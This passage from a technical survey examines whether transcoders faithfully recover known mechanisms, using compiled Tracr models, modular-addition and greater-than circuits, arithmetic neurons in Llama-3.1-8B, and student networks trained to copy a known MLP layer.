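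**An added mechanism** needs a layer with at least two units that can be active together. Suppose the program also marks the first token, with $\text{ReLU}(s_1)$ as the neuron. Tracr places independent elementwise operations in the same MLP layer where it can. A transcoder could then have three features:

$$\text{ReLU}(t+s_1-1), \quad \text{ReLU}(t-2s_1), \quad \text{ReLU}(s_1-2t)$$

The transcoder's first feature recognises "x in first position" and writes both answers, while the other features handle the cases where only one answer is true. The original network has no unit for this combination. The transcoder still reproduces the original's output exactly for every token at every position. If all tokens are equally common, it averages 7/16 active features per token, compared with 8/16 for the correct version.

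In the absolute-value network, the shortcut was worthwhile only with repeated training data, because it caused errors on nearby inputs. Here every input is 0 or 1, so there are no nearby inputs and the wrong mechanism has a lower loss even without repetition. Jacobian alignment would again be about 0.71 at a first-position "x", but one could fairly question why derivatives matter when inputs never take values between 0 and 1.

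These examples show how much the small number of inputs matters. There are 256 possible sequences, but the first MLP layer receives only 17 different vectors, one for each of the four tokens at each of the four positions, plus one for the marker that starts every sequence. Longer inputs, a larger vocabulary, or a dictionary too small to hold a lookup table would help. Programs whose MLP layers read numbers such as `frac_prevs` would also give a transcoder more varied inputs to fit.

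Compiled models offer a control that hand-built examples have lacked, a pair of models that produce the same outputs through different steps. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiled two programs that detect the letter a followed by b. One checks both letters with a single rule, and the other combines separate checks that the previous letter is a and the current one is b. Their outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters. If transcoders trained on the two models contained the same steps, at least one transcoder would be wrong.

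The sorting program would test the attribution graph as well as the transcoder. Its target positions affect the output only by determining where the second attention layer attends, and attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed. Even with a perfect transcoder, the graph would therefore miss the central step of the algorithm, because it would have no edge from the target positions to the sorted output.

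The same test is less precise on InterpBench's networks, because the benchmark specifies which MLP layer should compute `is_x` but not which neurons or directions it should use. Replacing the layer with a transcoder and swapping its whole output would mostly test whether the transcoder reconstructs that output well. Swapping a few features at a time would be more informative, because it could show whether a small group carries `is_x` and nothing else. Gupta and colleagues didn't evaluate sparse autoencoders on these networks, because each network performs one small task and has too few features for a meaningful result. They suggest training future networks to follow a program at the level of directions, which would provide the directions that InterpBench doesn't specify.

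Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried to make the networks richer by training several known circuits through the same MLP layer. The tasks included checking whether parentheses balance and removing repeated letters, and a token at the start indicated which task to perform. They hoped this would produce neurons with several functions, but ran out of time to check whether it did or to train sparse autoencoders on the networks.

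They also raised a problem that applies equally to transcoders. If the learned features don't match the program, either the features are wrong or training failed to put the program into the network. Swap tests on the network can rule out some training failures, but only at the level of whole layers and attention heads. A compiled model avoids this doubt because the compiler set every weight. That makes Tracr the better place to start, even though Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

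## Networks reverse-engineered after training: modular addition, greater-than and arithmetic

Most of the networks that researchers understand well learned their algorithms in training, and researchers worked those algorithms out afterwards. These networks are closer than compiled ones to the networks people want to explain, and one of them is a language model with eight billion parameters. But they lack a compiler's guarantee that the network follows a known program, so a transcoder test on them is only as reliable as the earlier analysis.

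### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network saw 30% of the possible pairs during training and learned to get the others right too. They then worked out its algorithm, which has three steps:

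1. The embedding turns each number $a$ into points on several circles, with coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network uses five values of $k$, the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the points for $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$.
3. The output weights give each possible answer $c$ a score that is roughly the sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies.

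For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. For $c=37$, the difference $a+b-c$ is 113, a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines are 1 and the score is 5. For $c=38$, the cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the score is about −2. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one, but with all five, every wrong answer scores clearly lower.

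The evidence for this account is good. Ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, account for nearly everything the output weights read from the layer. A single wave in $a+b$ explains between 93% and 98% of the variance along each direction. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula in step 3, its loss on unseen pairs fell.

### What a faithful transcoder would contain

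The 2023 analysis describes what enters and leaves the MLP layer but not what happens in between, which we need to know to test a transcoder. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyses that missing step in a closely related transformer that adds modulo 59 and gives both numbers constant, equal attention.

In that network, the MLP reads the average of the two points on each circle. For a frequency $w$, the average lies at the angle $\theta = w(a+b)/2$, or directly opposite, and the layer has to double this angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one angle $\phi$ and writes in the direction $2\phi$. The neurons' preferred angles are spread around the circle, so their contributions add up to a vector at the angle $2\theta = w(a+b)$. Yip and colleagues describe the sum as a numerical estimate of the integral

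$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}(\cos(\theta-\phi))\,\cos(2\phi-wc)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron supplies one of the rectangles that approximate the area under the curve.

A transcoder can't represent $\cos(w(a+b))$ with a single feature, even though that quantity is a step in the algorithm. A feature switches on in one direction of its input and never has a negative activation, so doubling an angle takes several features with preferred angles spread around a circle. Five features spaced 72° apart give the doubled angle to within about 2°. On average, two or three of the five are active at a time, so 25 features could cover all five frequencies with about a dozen active, compared with the 512 neurons in the 2023 network.

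This transcoder would perform the same calculation with fewer rectangles, but it would score badly if its features were compared with individual neurons. A neuron halfway between two features is 36° from the nearer one, so their encoders have a cosine similarity of 0.81. Their output angles are twice as far apart, at 72°, so their decoders have a similarity of 0.31.

The sparsity penalty could push training towards a less faithful solution. With a large dictionary, many features could each cover a small arc of the circle, with only one active per frequency, which would split the units into narrow cases. Memorising individual sums would be harder, at least with constant attention, because the MLP's input for $(a, b)$ lies exactly halfway between its inputs for $(a, a)$ and $(b, b)$. Any feature that switches on for $(a, b)$ must therefore also switch on for at least one of $(a, a)$ and $(b,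 b)$.

There appears to be no published test of a transcoder on modular addition. The nearest comparison is *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), which tests another method for finding features on five transformers that add modulo 113. The method rotates each layer's activations, drops directions that don't affect the next layer, and aligns the rest so that each one affects as few later directions as possible. Unlike a transcoder, it never has more features than the layer has dimensions. The paper compares it with principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which the activations vary most.

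The new method was better than principal component analysis at leaving out irrelevant directions. In the middle layer, about 14 principal components across the five networks had no apparent use, compared with three of the new method's features. Features that stood for a single frequency were about equally common with both methods in four networks and clearly more common with the new method in the fifth. Connections across the MLP layer were sparser in three networks and denser in two. An automatic search for groups of connected features only sometimes separated the frequencies. Because the algorithm was known, the researchers could see which of its aims the method had achieved. It did least well across the MLP, the layer that a transcoder replaces.

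### Later accounts of the same computation

Researchers have revised the description of these networks several times since 2023. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that similar transformers learn two different algorithms. The Clock, which Nanda and colleagues had already found, adds the angles of the two points by multiplying their coordinates. The Pizza, which appears in the network that Yip and colleagues studied, averages the points and computes the answer from the average's position inside the circle. It needs no multiplication, only something like an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

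The Clock and Pizza algorithms predict different scores. In the Pizza, the score for each frequency has an extra factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, so scores should be lower when $a$ and $b$ lie on opposite sides of the circle. For a transformer with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. In a transformer with ordinary attention, the score for the correct answer depended much less on $a-b$, as the Clock predicts.

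Two later papers dispute that these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both kinds of network approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining its remainders under several divisors. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance within a frequency, and the inputs formed the disc that Zhong and colleagues had described only for the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock representation is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

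This disagreement affects how to judge a transcoder. In the Clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it, attention does the multiplication, so $\cos(w(a+b))$ is already present in the MLP's input and the layer's features should mostly pass it on. According to the later accounts, the MLP receives one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, and its neurons have to combine them. A transcoder with rings of features at different angles would be right only under the later accounts.

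Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, found another discrepancy in the original network for addition modulo 113. If its MLP multiplied the two points exactly, moving one input point around a tiny circle would move the output around a circle too. In the trained network the output traces an ellipse, typically 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it is wide, depending on the frequency. At between 1% and 21% of the points tested, the output goes round in the opposite direction. The network still gets all 12,769 sums right, and the amount of distortion at an input was almost unrelated to how clearly the right answer won.

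These distortions appear only when the inputs vary continuously, which real tokens never do, but they matter for Jacobian alignment because it compares derivatives. A transcoder that multiplied the points exactly would follow the published algorithm and give the right sums, but its derivatives would differ from the layer's. Researchers should therefore compare the transcoder's Jacobian with the trained layer's, not the idealised algorithm's.

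In all these accounts, the layer's output represents $a+b$ as waves at a few frequencies, but the accounts differ on how the layer computes that output. This makes the network a poor standard for testing a transcoder, because training already checks the transcoder's output and the open question is whether its mechanism is right.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

The greater-than task uses a real language model, GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that a set of MLP neurons together lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to describe the same circuit in terms of features.

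*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, repeated the exercise with a CLT. Goodfire trained the CLT on 100 million tokens, with 49,152 features in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. On average 79 features were active, and the token accuracy was 59%, in line with what Ameisen and colleagues reported. Goodfire drew an attribution graph for the prompt about 1711 and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely answers. It then ran the same sentence with about 100 different starting years and measured how much each feature raised or lowered the score of every possible end year.

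Many of the selected features favoured later years, and the examples that activated them most were often tokens just before a large number. Others looked unlike the neurons from 2023. The table shows some of the features that Goodfire picked out by hand:

| Type of feature | Starting years that activate it | End years it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Little dependence on the starting year | Nearly all | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
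| Narrow range | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| Single year | 11 | Around 11 |
| Wrong direction | Below 27 | The same low years |
| Parity | Odd years | Even years |
| Last digit | Mostly years ending in 1 | Years ending in 2 |

The first type puzzled Goodfire because such a feature promotes 62 even when the war starts in 1790. But the formula used for the measurement means that no single feature could do otherwise. The score is the feature's activation times the match between its summed decoder vectors and the end year:

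$$\text{effect}(\text{start}, \text{end}) = a(\text{start}) \times s(\text{end})$$

The second factor is the same for every prompt, so the starting year can make a feature's whole pattern stronger or weaker but can't move the point where low scores turn into high ones. The same is true of a neuron with one fixed set of output weights, so the greater-than comparison has to come from several units with different patterns.

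Suppose three units have thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 for the last two digits of a year. Each is active when the starting year is above its threshold, and adds 1 to every end year above that threshold. For a start in 1760, the first two are active, so end years above 50 get 2, those from 26 to 50 get 1, and earlier ones get 0. Together, the units compute a rough greater-than, although each does something simpler. A feature that is always active and favours late years could be part of such a scheme, so it isn't a mismatch just because it doesn't depend on the starting year.

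Training might split the units in the same scheme, because one narrow feature for starting years 51 to 75 could write the scores 0, 1 and 2 at once. It would replace two active features with one, so most sparsity penalties would favour it. In the extreme case, splitting would produce a table with a feature for every starting year.

Goodfire's feature specific to 1711 looks like part of such a table, but one prompt can't show how common these features are. The graph for 1711 could include any feature specific to that year, but none that is active only for another year, such as 1747. Goodfire suspects that other prompts would reveal many more narrow features. It also notes that averaging over many prompts, as Hanna and colleagues did, might remove distracting features and leave a circuit more like theirs. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by drawing graphs for twenty or thirty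 starting years and counting how many important features recur.

The measurement also has problems. Researchers designed and validated it for components of the original network, such as neurons, which write to one place. A CLT feature may write to every later layer, so Goodfire added up all of its decoder vectors. The sum includes what the feature writes directly but not what it causes other features to do. For some features, the measurement also didn't match the ordinary text that activated them. For instance, the feature that responded only to 1711 in the test sentences was active before small numbers in timestamps, forum posts and technical specifications. It may be a general feature for small numbers that passes its threshold for only one of the test years.

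Goodfire also didn't remove any of these features from GPT-2 to see what changed, so the replication doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses them. The CLT did find features relevant to a known task without the targeted experiments of the 2023 study.

### Addition in Llama-3.1-8B

Removal experiments do exist for addition in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how it answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then turns 14 into February. It uses much the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums, and most of the addition happens in the MLP at layer 18.

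To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues first looked for a small subspace that carried the answer, which they tested by swapping its contents between prompts. They then measured what fraction of the length of each neuron's output vector lay in this subspace. For addition, the subspace has 16 of 4,096 dimensions, so the fraction for a random vector would be about 0.06. Only 28 of the layer's roughly 14,000 neurons exceeded 0.4.

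Each of the 28 neurons responds to the sum periodically, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to directions that represent the same period. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 5 together produce a vector whose angle represents 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The neurons with period 10 do the same for the last digit. Removing all 28 neurons lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing all the other neurons in the layer left accuracy at 86%. The errors were mostly in sums of two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues think their threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

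Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same mechanism in three transcoders for this layer. They applied the same threshold to the features' decoder vectors and found 50, 48 and 87 features that write to the subspace, with the same periods as the neurons. Of the 87 features in the last transcoder, 63 had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to one of the 28 neurons, and their activations over all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99 resembled those of the matching neurons. The other 24 matched less well, and only ten of them were active on addition prompts.

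Llama's neurons can have positive or negative activations, while these features have only positive ones, so a faithful transcoder may need two features for each neuron, or 56 for the 28 neurons. Having 63 features therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the transcoder split the neurons.

Some further splitting might be unavoidable, because each of Llama's neurons multiplies two readings of its input. In the questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting point and the other from the number of steps. If the readings $g$ and $u$ are always 0 or 1, a single feature $\text{ReLU}(g+u-1)$ gives their product exactly. But if both are 2, the product is 4 and the feature gives 3. A transcoder needs more features to match the neuron's output over its full range. These extra features would result from the transcoder's design and wouldn't be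 a sign that it had found the wrong mechanism.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then subtracted the features' contributions from the output of the real MLP layer and measured accuracy on addition:

| What they removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 well-matched features | 75.2% |
| The same 63, subtracted twice over | 43.7% |
| The other 24, subtracted one to four times over | No noticeable effect |

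Removing all 87 features does nearly as much damage as removing the neurons, which is the closest agreement so far between a transcoder and a known mechanism in a language model. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 poorly matched features artefacts of incomplete training, because removing only those features does no damage.

The figures don't quite support this. Removing the 63 features causes a 19-point drop, and removing the 24 as well causes a further 45-point drop. If both groups simply carried shares of one signal, the 24 would have to carry a larger share than the 63, because removing them after the 63 does more damage than subtracting the 63 a second time. But the 24 would also have to carry less than a quarter of the share of the 63, because subtracting the 24 four times does less damage than subtracting the 63 once. The 24 may carry something the model needs only when the 63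 are gone, as a backup would, unless the measurements differ in some way the write-up doesn't mention. Removing the 24 gradually after the 63, and comparing the result with the removal of random features of similar size, would help explain the figures.

The 24 features might also correspond to neurons outside the list of 28. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared decoders only with the listed neurons, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that the list is incomplete. Comparing the decoders with every neuron in the layer would be easy. The activations of all 28 neurons together could predict those of the poorly matched features, although no single neuron could. This is some evidence against missing neurons as the explanation, and it suggests that these features blend several known neurons.

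The removal experiment is also weak evidence that any of the 87 features correspond to real units in Llama. The researchers chose features that write to the subspace that carries the sum, so subtracting what they write is likely to damage the answer whether or not Llama has units like them. The drop in accuracy shows that what the features write matters, but the evidence that the 63 correspond to real units comes from their similarity to the neurons' weights and activations.

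### Transcoder errors or missed detail

An unexpected feature may be an error or a real detail that the first analysis missed. Parity features are probably the best candidates for missed detail. Feucht and colleagues found two neurons in Llama that respond to whether a sum is odd or even. Removing just these two shifted the model's predictions towards neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. So a language model can have a real parity mechanism even though the task is to produce the full sum.

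An analysis can easily overlook parity. An earlier study, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), looked for periodic patterns in how models represent numbers. Its analysis detected a pattern with period 2 (parity) when it covered 360 numbers but not when it covered 361, although other tests in the study showed that the model uses this pattern.

GPT-2's greater-than circuit could have a similar gap. An analysis that tests only whether a unit favours later years over earlier ones will miss a unit that favours even years over odd ones. Goodfire's parity feature was also active between the halves of pairs such as "pros and cons", which suggests that it is a general feature for opposites that also affects years. This is still a guess, but researchers could test it by removing the feature's contribution from GPT-2 and checking whether the balance of odd and even answers changes.

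The narrow greater-than features look more like errors, or at least like needless splitting. The published neurons respond to broad ranges of years, narrow features reduce the sparsity penalty, and a CLT with nearly 600,000 features has plenty of room for them. Comparing derivatives could test this better than looking at the shape of a feature's response. If GPT-2 handles 1711 and 1712 with the same broad neurons, the derivatives of its MLP layers should be similar for the two prompts, but a feature that is active only for 1711 would contribute to the CLT's derivatives only on that prompt.

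Counting units can't settle the matter, because one step may need several units. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained a two-layer transformer to find an earlier copy of a marker token and repeat the token that followed it. They designed the task to require two steps, and their method for splitting a network's weights into parts recovered both. Five of the six attention matrices needed one part each. The sixth needed 11, probably because it had to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens.

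Designing a task that only one algorithm can solve gives a firmer standard than working out the algorithm after training. Even so, Christensen and Smith found it hard to establish the ground truth for their small transformer. Their network has no MLP layers, so it can't be used to test a transcoder, but a similar task that required an MLP step between the two attention steps would make such a test possible.

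## A language model with known units, and students trained to copy a known layer

Hand-built and compiled networks don't process natural language, and researchers know only a few of the algorithms inside GPT-2 or Llama. Korznikov and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by training a language model whose MLP layers already have the form of a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski took an ordinary layer from Gemma 3 4B and trained new layers of the same design to copy it. In both experiments, training could have found an exact copy of the original neurons, but it recovered only some of them, even though the outputs were accurate.

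### Eight active neurons per layer

The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues has five layers and keeps a vector of 256 numbers for each token. Its training text was TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{out}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{in}\,x)\big)$$

with K = 8, so only eight neurons are active for each token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by a known activation. Nobody has to extract this description afterwards, because the network never had any other form.

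This is one of 35 models that they trained with different widths and values of K. Models with fewer active neurons made worse predictions, but extra width made up for this. According to a formula fitted to the 35 results, a model that goes from 64 active neurons to eight needs only about 2.3 times as many neurons to predict equally well. But very wide and sparse layers wasted neurons. In the most extreme model, 22.9% of neurons were almost never active, compared with 3.5% in the model chosen for the tests.

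A sparse neuron isn't necessarily readable, so GPT-4o-mini was used to test readability separately on 100 random neurons. It described each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in 20 new examples. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 66.7% for one with the same width, so most of the gain comes from sparsity. One neuron in layer 2 responds to the moral at the end of a story, as in "learned a hard lesson", and one in layer 4 responds to loud noises.

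Small groups of neurons were enough to reproduce single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only 11 MLP neurons left on, the model kept about 95% of that probability. Removing just those 11 cut the probability to a fifth. Over 16 prompts, the circuits that reached 95% had a median size of 12 neurons.

These circuits are weaker evidence than the readability scores. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 90% of the word's probability in place, so the model must have other ways to predict it. The search also picked neurons for their effect on the answer with everything else switched off, which never happens when the model runs normally. The recovery test doesn't depend on the circuits, because it needs only the neurons' weights.

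### Recovering the neurons of layer 2

Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on layer 2 with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, the same numbers as in the layer itself. Copying $V_{in}$ into the encoder and $V_{out}$ into the decoder would therefore have been a perfect solution. They also trained a sparse autoencoder of the same size on the layer's outputs. They scored both by mean-max cosine similarity, the average similarity between each true vector and its closest learned one.

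The transcoder left about 1% of the output variance unexplained, against 3.8% for the autoencoder. Its output vectors scored 0.709 and the autoencoder's 0.465. The transcoder's input vectors scored lower, at 0.564. An autoencoder has no counterpart to these, because it never receives the layer's input. The researchers repeated the test with other settings and three random starts for each:

| Sparsity method | Transcoder error | Input vectors | Output vectors | Autoencoder error | Output vectors |
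|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 8 | 0.009 | 0.564 | 0.709 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| TopK, K = 4 | 0.024 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.068 | 0.378 |
| TopK, K = 16 | 0.007 | 0.593 | 0.720 | 0.025 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, K = 8 | 0.010 | 0.564 | 0.701 | 0.045 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, K = 8 | 0.036 | 0.422 | 0.559 | 0.053 | 0.365 |

BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. Matryoshka training also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the output without the rest.

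To interpret these scores, we need to know what random vectors would get. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 256 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{256} = 0.0625$. The largest of 8,192 such values typically lies about 3.8 standard deviations above zero, so the best match would score about

$$3.8 \times 0.0625 \approx 0.24$$

Real weights aren't spread evenly over all directions, which raises the score expected by chance. If they mostly varied within 100 dimensions, chance matches would score about 0.37. Comparing the transcoder for layer 2 with the neurons of another layer would give a better baseline. Even so, the score of 0.709 is clearly above chance and clearly below 1.

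The output vectors' average cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45°, and the input vectors' average of 0.564 corresponds to 56°. Because these are averages, it could also be that 62% of the output vectors are exactly right and the rest are no better than chance. The scores hardly varied between random starts, but each run may have recovered different neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues see the result as favourable to transcoders. They point out that the transcoder has the harder task, since it must learn both when each neuron is active and what it writes, while the autoencoder receives as input the same layer output it must reproduce. The layer also suits the autoencoder perfectly, because every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list. They conclude that having to match the layer's function keeps a transcoder from learning convenient but unfaithful features.

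In the table, the transcoder with K = 4 and the autoencoder with K = 16 have almost the same error, but their output vectors score 0.661 and 0.469, so better fit alone doesn't explain the transcoder's advantage. Learning the function does recover more of the true neurons than rebuilding the output. But low output error doesn't guarantee that a transcoder has found the true solution. This one had the right width, form and number of active features, and it found a solution with almost no output error that is still some distance from the true one.

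### Why an accurate copy can have the wrong vectors

Part of the gap may be harmless, especially for the input vectors. Suppose a neuron's input weights are (1, 1), but the second coordinate of the input is always zero. A feature with weights (1, 0) is then active on exactly the same inputs, although its cosine similarity to the neuron is only 0.71. Correcting the second weight would not reduce the training loss. The difference would matter only if an intervention changed the second coordinate. Researchers could find out how much of the gap is harmless in this way by comparing when each feature and its closest neuron are active.

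Output vectors have less of this freedom, since any error in one shows up whenever the feature is active. But most neurons are rarely active. With eight of the 8,192 neurons active on each token, the average neuron is active on one token in 1,024, and the "lesson" neuron on about three in 10,000. A transcoder can get many of these rare neurons wrong and still have a small average error.

Training may also get stuck in a poor solution. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) studied how to recover a network's weights from its inputs and outputs. In its much smaller experiments, students as wide as the original network got stuck this way, while students four times as wide reliably reached almost zero error. In such a student, each original neuron appears at least once, and the surplus neurons are duplicates or cancel each other out. The method therefore trains several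 wide students and keeps the weight vectors that recur in all of them.

On this account, a transcoder with exactly 8,192 features is the hardest kind to train. Korznikov and colleagues used that size so that scores would be comparable, but four times as many features would raise the chance level only from about 0.24 to 0.26. Better scores from a wider transcoder would suggest that training was the obstacle. A wider transcoder might also split neurons into several features, which this score doesn't penalise.

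### Students that copy a Gemma layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the remaining differences between copy and original. Their teacher, the network to be copied, was the MLP at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons. The students were MLPs of the same type with 10,240 neurons or fewer. They were trained for about 330 million tokens to minimise the squared error of the output, with no limit on active neurons and no sparsity penalty. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a teacher neuron as matched if its input and output weights each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to those of a single student neuron.

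| Neurons in the student | Teacher neurons with a match | Matches per 100 student neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 73 |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 56 |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25 |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 7 |

Even the full-width student missed more than a quarter of the neurons, and at a threshold of 0.9 it missed almost half. As in the Sparse Transformer, output weights were easier to recover than input weights. Many neurons had a perfectly aligned output vector but a less accurate input vector.

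The sparsity penalty is a likely cause of the mismatches in the hand-built networks, but it can't explain the missing neurons here, because these students were trained without it. Ordinary training on squared error was enough to produce a different set of units.

A student with 1,280 neurons can't copy 10,240, but the narrower students also copied fewer neurons than they had room for, as the last column shows. From the widest student to the narrowest, the number of matches fell about 80-fold, while the unexplained variance rose only from 2.3% to 15.2%. Judged by its outputs, the narrowest student is a rough copy of the layer, but it contains almost none of the layer's neurons.

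Theory suggests that a narrow student could behave differently. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023), in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, studied teachers whose neurons all matter equally and respond to orthogonal directions. They compared students in which each neuron either copies one teacher neuron or averages a group of them. The best of these students copies with every neuron but one, which averages the remaining teacher neurons. If the teacher has eight neurons and the student four, three copy one neuron each and the fourth averages the other five. They proved this for a smooth activation function, and experiments with ReLU gave similar results.

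If a Gemma student followed this pattern, nearly all of its neurons would have a match. But the real layer doesn't meet the theory's assumptions. Its 10,240 neurons can't all read directions at right angles to each other, because its input has only 2,560 dimensions. Some neurons also matter far more to the output than others.

### Loud neurons survive

The best predictor of which neurons a student copies was activation energy, Shabalin and Piotrowski's term for a neuron's average squared activation over many tokens. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens and another has an activation of 1 equally often. Their energies are 1 and 0.01. If their output weights have the same length, leaving out the first neuron adds 100 times as much squared error as leaving out the second. Energies in this layer span four orders of magnitude, so copying some neurons reduces the error much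 more than copying others.

If we pick one matched and one unmatched neuron at random, the matched one has the higher energy 73% of the time in the full-width student. This rises to 83%, 90% and 94% with each successive halving of the width, so matching depends more strongly on energy in narrower students.

A transcoder trained on squared error should have the same bias. This is a concern because a neuron with a small output may still be important if later layers are very sensitive to the direction it writes in, and squared error doesn't account for that sensitivity.

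The same preference appeared in a real transcoder trained on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs and only a few process each token. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base has 131,584 neurons in total. A typical transcoder for a model of that size has about twice that many features, enough for each neuron to have one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. But only 25.6% of the neurons had any matching feature, and those active more often were more likely to have one. Starting the encoders at the neurons' own input directions raised the share to 44.0%, which suggests that random starting weights are only part of the problem.

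### What the other student neurons do

Korznikov and colleagues compressed layer 2 of the Sparse Transformer into a student MLP with 1,024 neurons, an eighth of the original number, and set no limit on how many could be active. The student left 7.8% of the variance unexplained. Each teacher neuron's activity was concentrated on about 20 student neurons, while each student neuron drew on about 150 teacher neurons. One student neuron combined a teacher neuron that predicts parts of the body after "own", one that predicts verbs after "they", and two others unrelated to either.

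The student neurons' weights were also mixtures of their teachers' weights. Averaging the weight vectors of a student neuron's teachers, in proportion to their influence, gave a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.60 to the student neuron's own, compared with 0.15 for shuffled neurons. The compressed layer therefore has superposition with a known origin. A transcoder trained on it would face a harder and more relevant test than one trained on the original layer, because it would have to separate neurons that the compression had mixed.

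Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a student trained on Gemma could reproduce a neuron's effect without having a copy of the neuron. For each teacher neuron, they measured how far the output pointed along the neuron's output vector, and compared tokens where the neuron was among the 32 most active with all other tokens. They counted the neuron as represented if the student's difference between the two groups was at least 70% of the teacher's. In the student with 2,560 neurons, about 9% of teacher neurons had a match under a more lenient threshold, and another 7% were represented without a match.

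Neuron 4300, which responds to an opening bracket before an aside, is one of the teacher's neurons without a match in the student. The student's neuron for opening brackets responds to brackets before citations instead, and it pushes the output the wrong way along neuron 4300's direction. A neuron for dashes compensates, with help from neurons for commas and digits. Neuron 4300 is highly active in the teacher on 87 of the 100 tokens that most activate the dash neuron. The student gets the effect roughly right because several kinds of punctuation occur in similar places. Someone reading the student's neurons would find no unit for bracketed asides, and might conclude that the layer treats them like dashes.

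The distinction between represented and missing neurons is not sharp, however. A regression on the student's activations explained 62% of the activation variance of represented neurons that had no match, and 53% for neurons of similar energy that were neither matched nor represented.

### Whether neurons are the right standard

All these scores treat the original neurons as the correct answer. This is easy to defend for the Sparse Transformer because its layers compute with eight neurons at a time, and most of the sampled neurons have a describable function. But the design doesn't guarantee one concept per neuron. If the model had divided one concept among three neurons, a transcoder with a single feature for that concept might give the better explanation and would still lose points.

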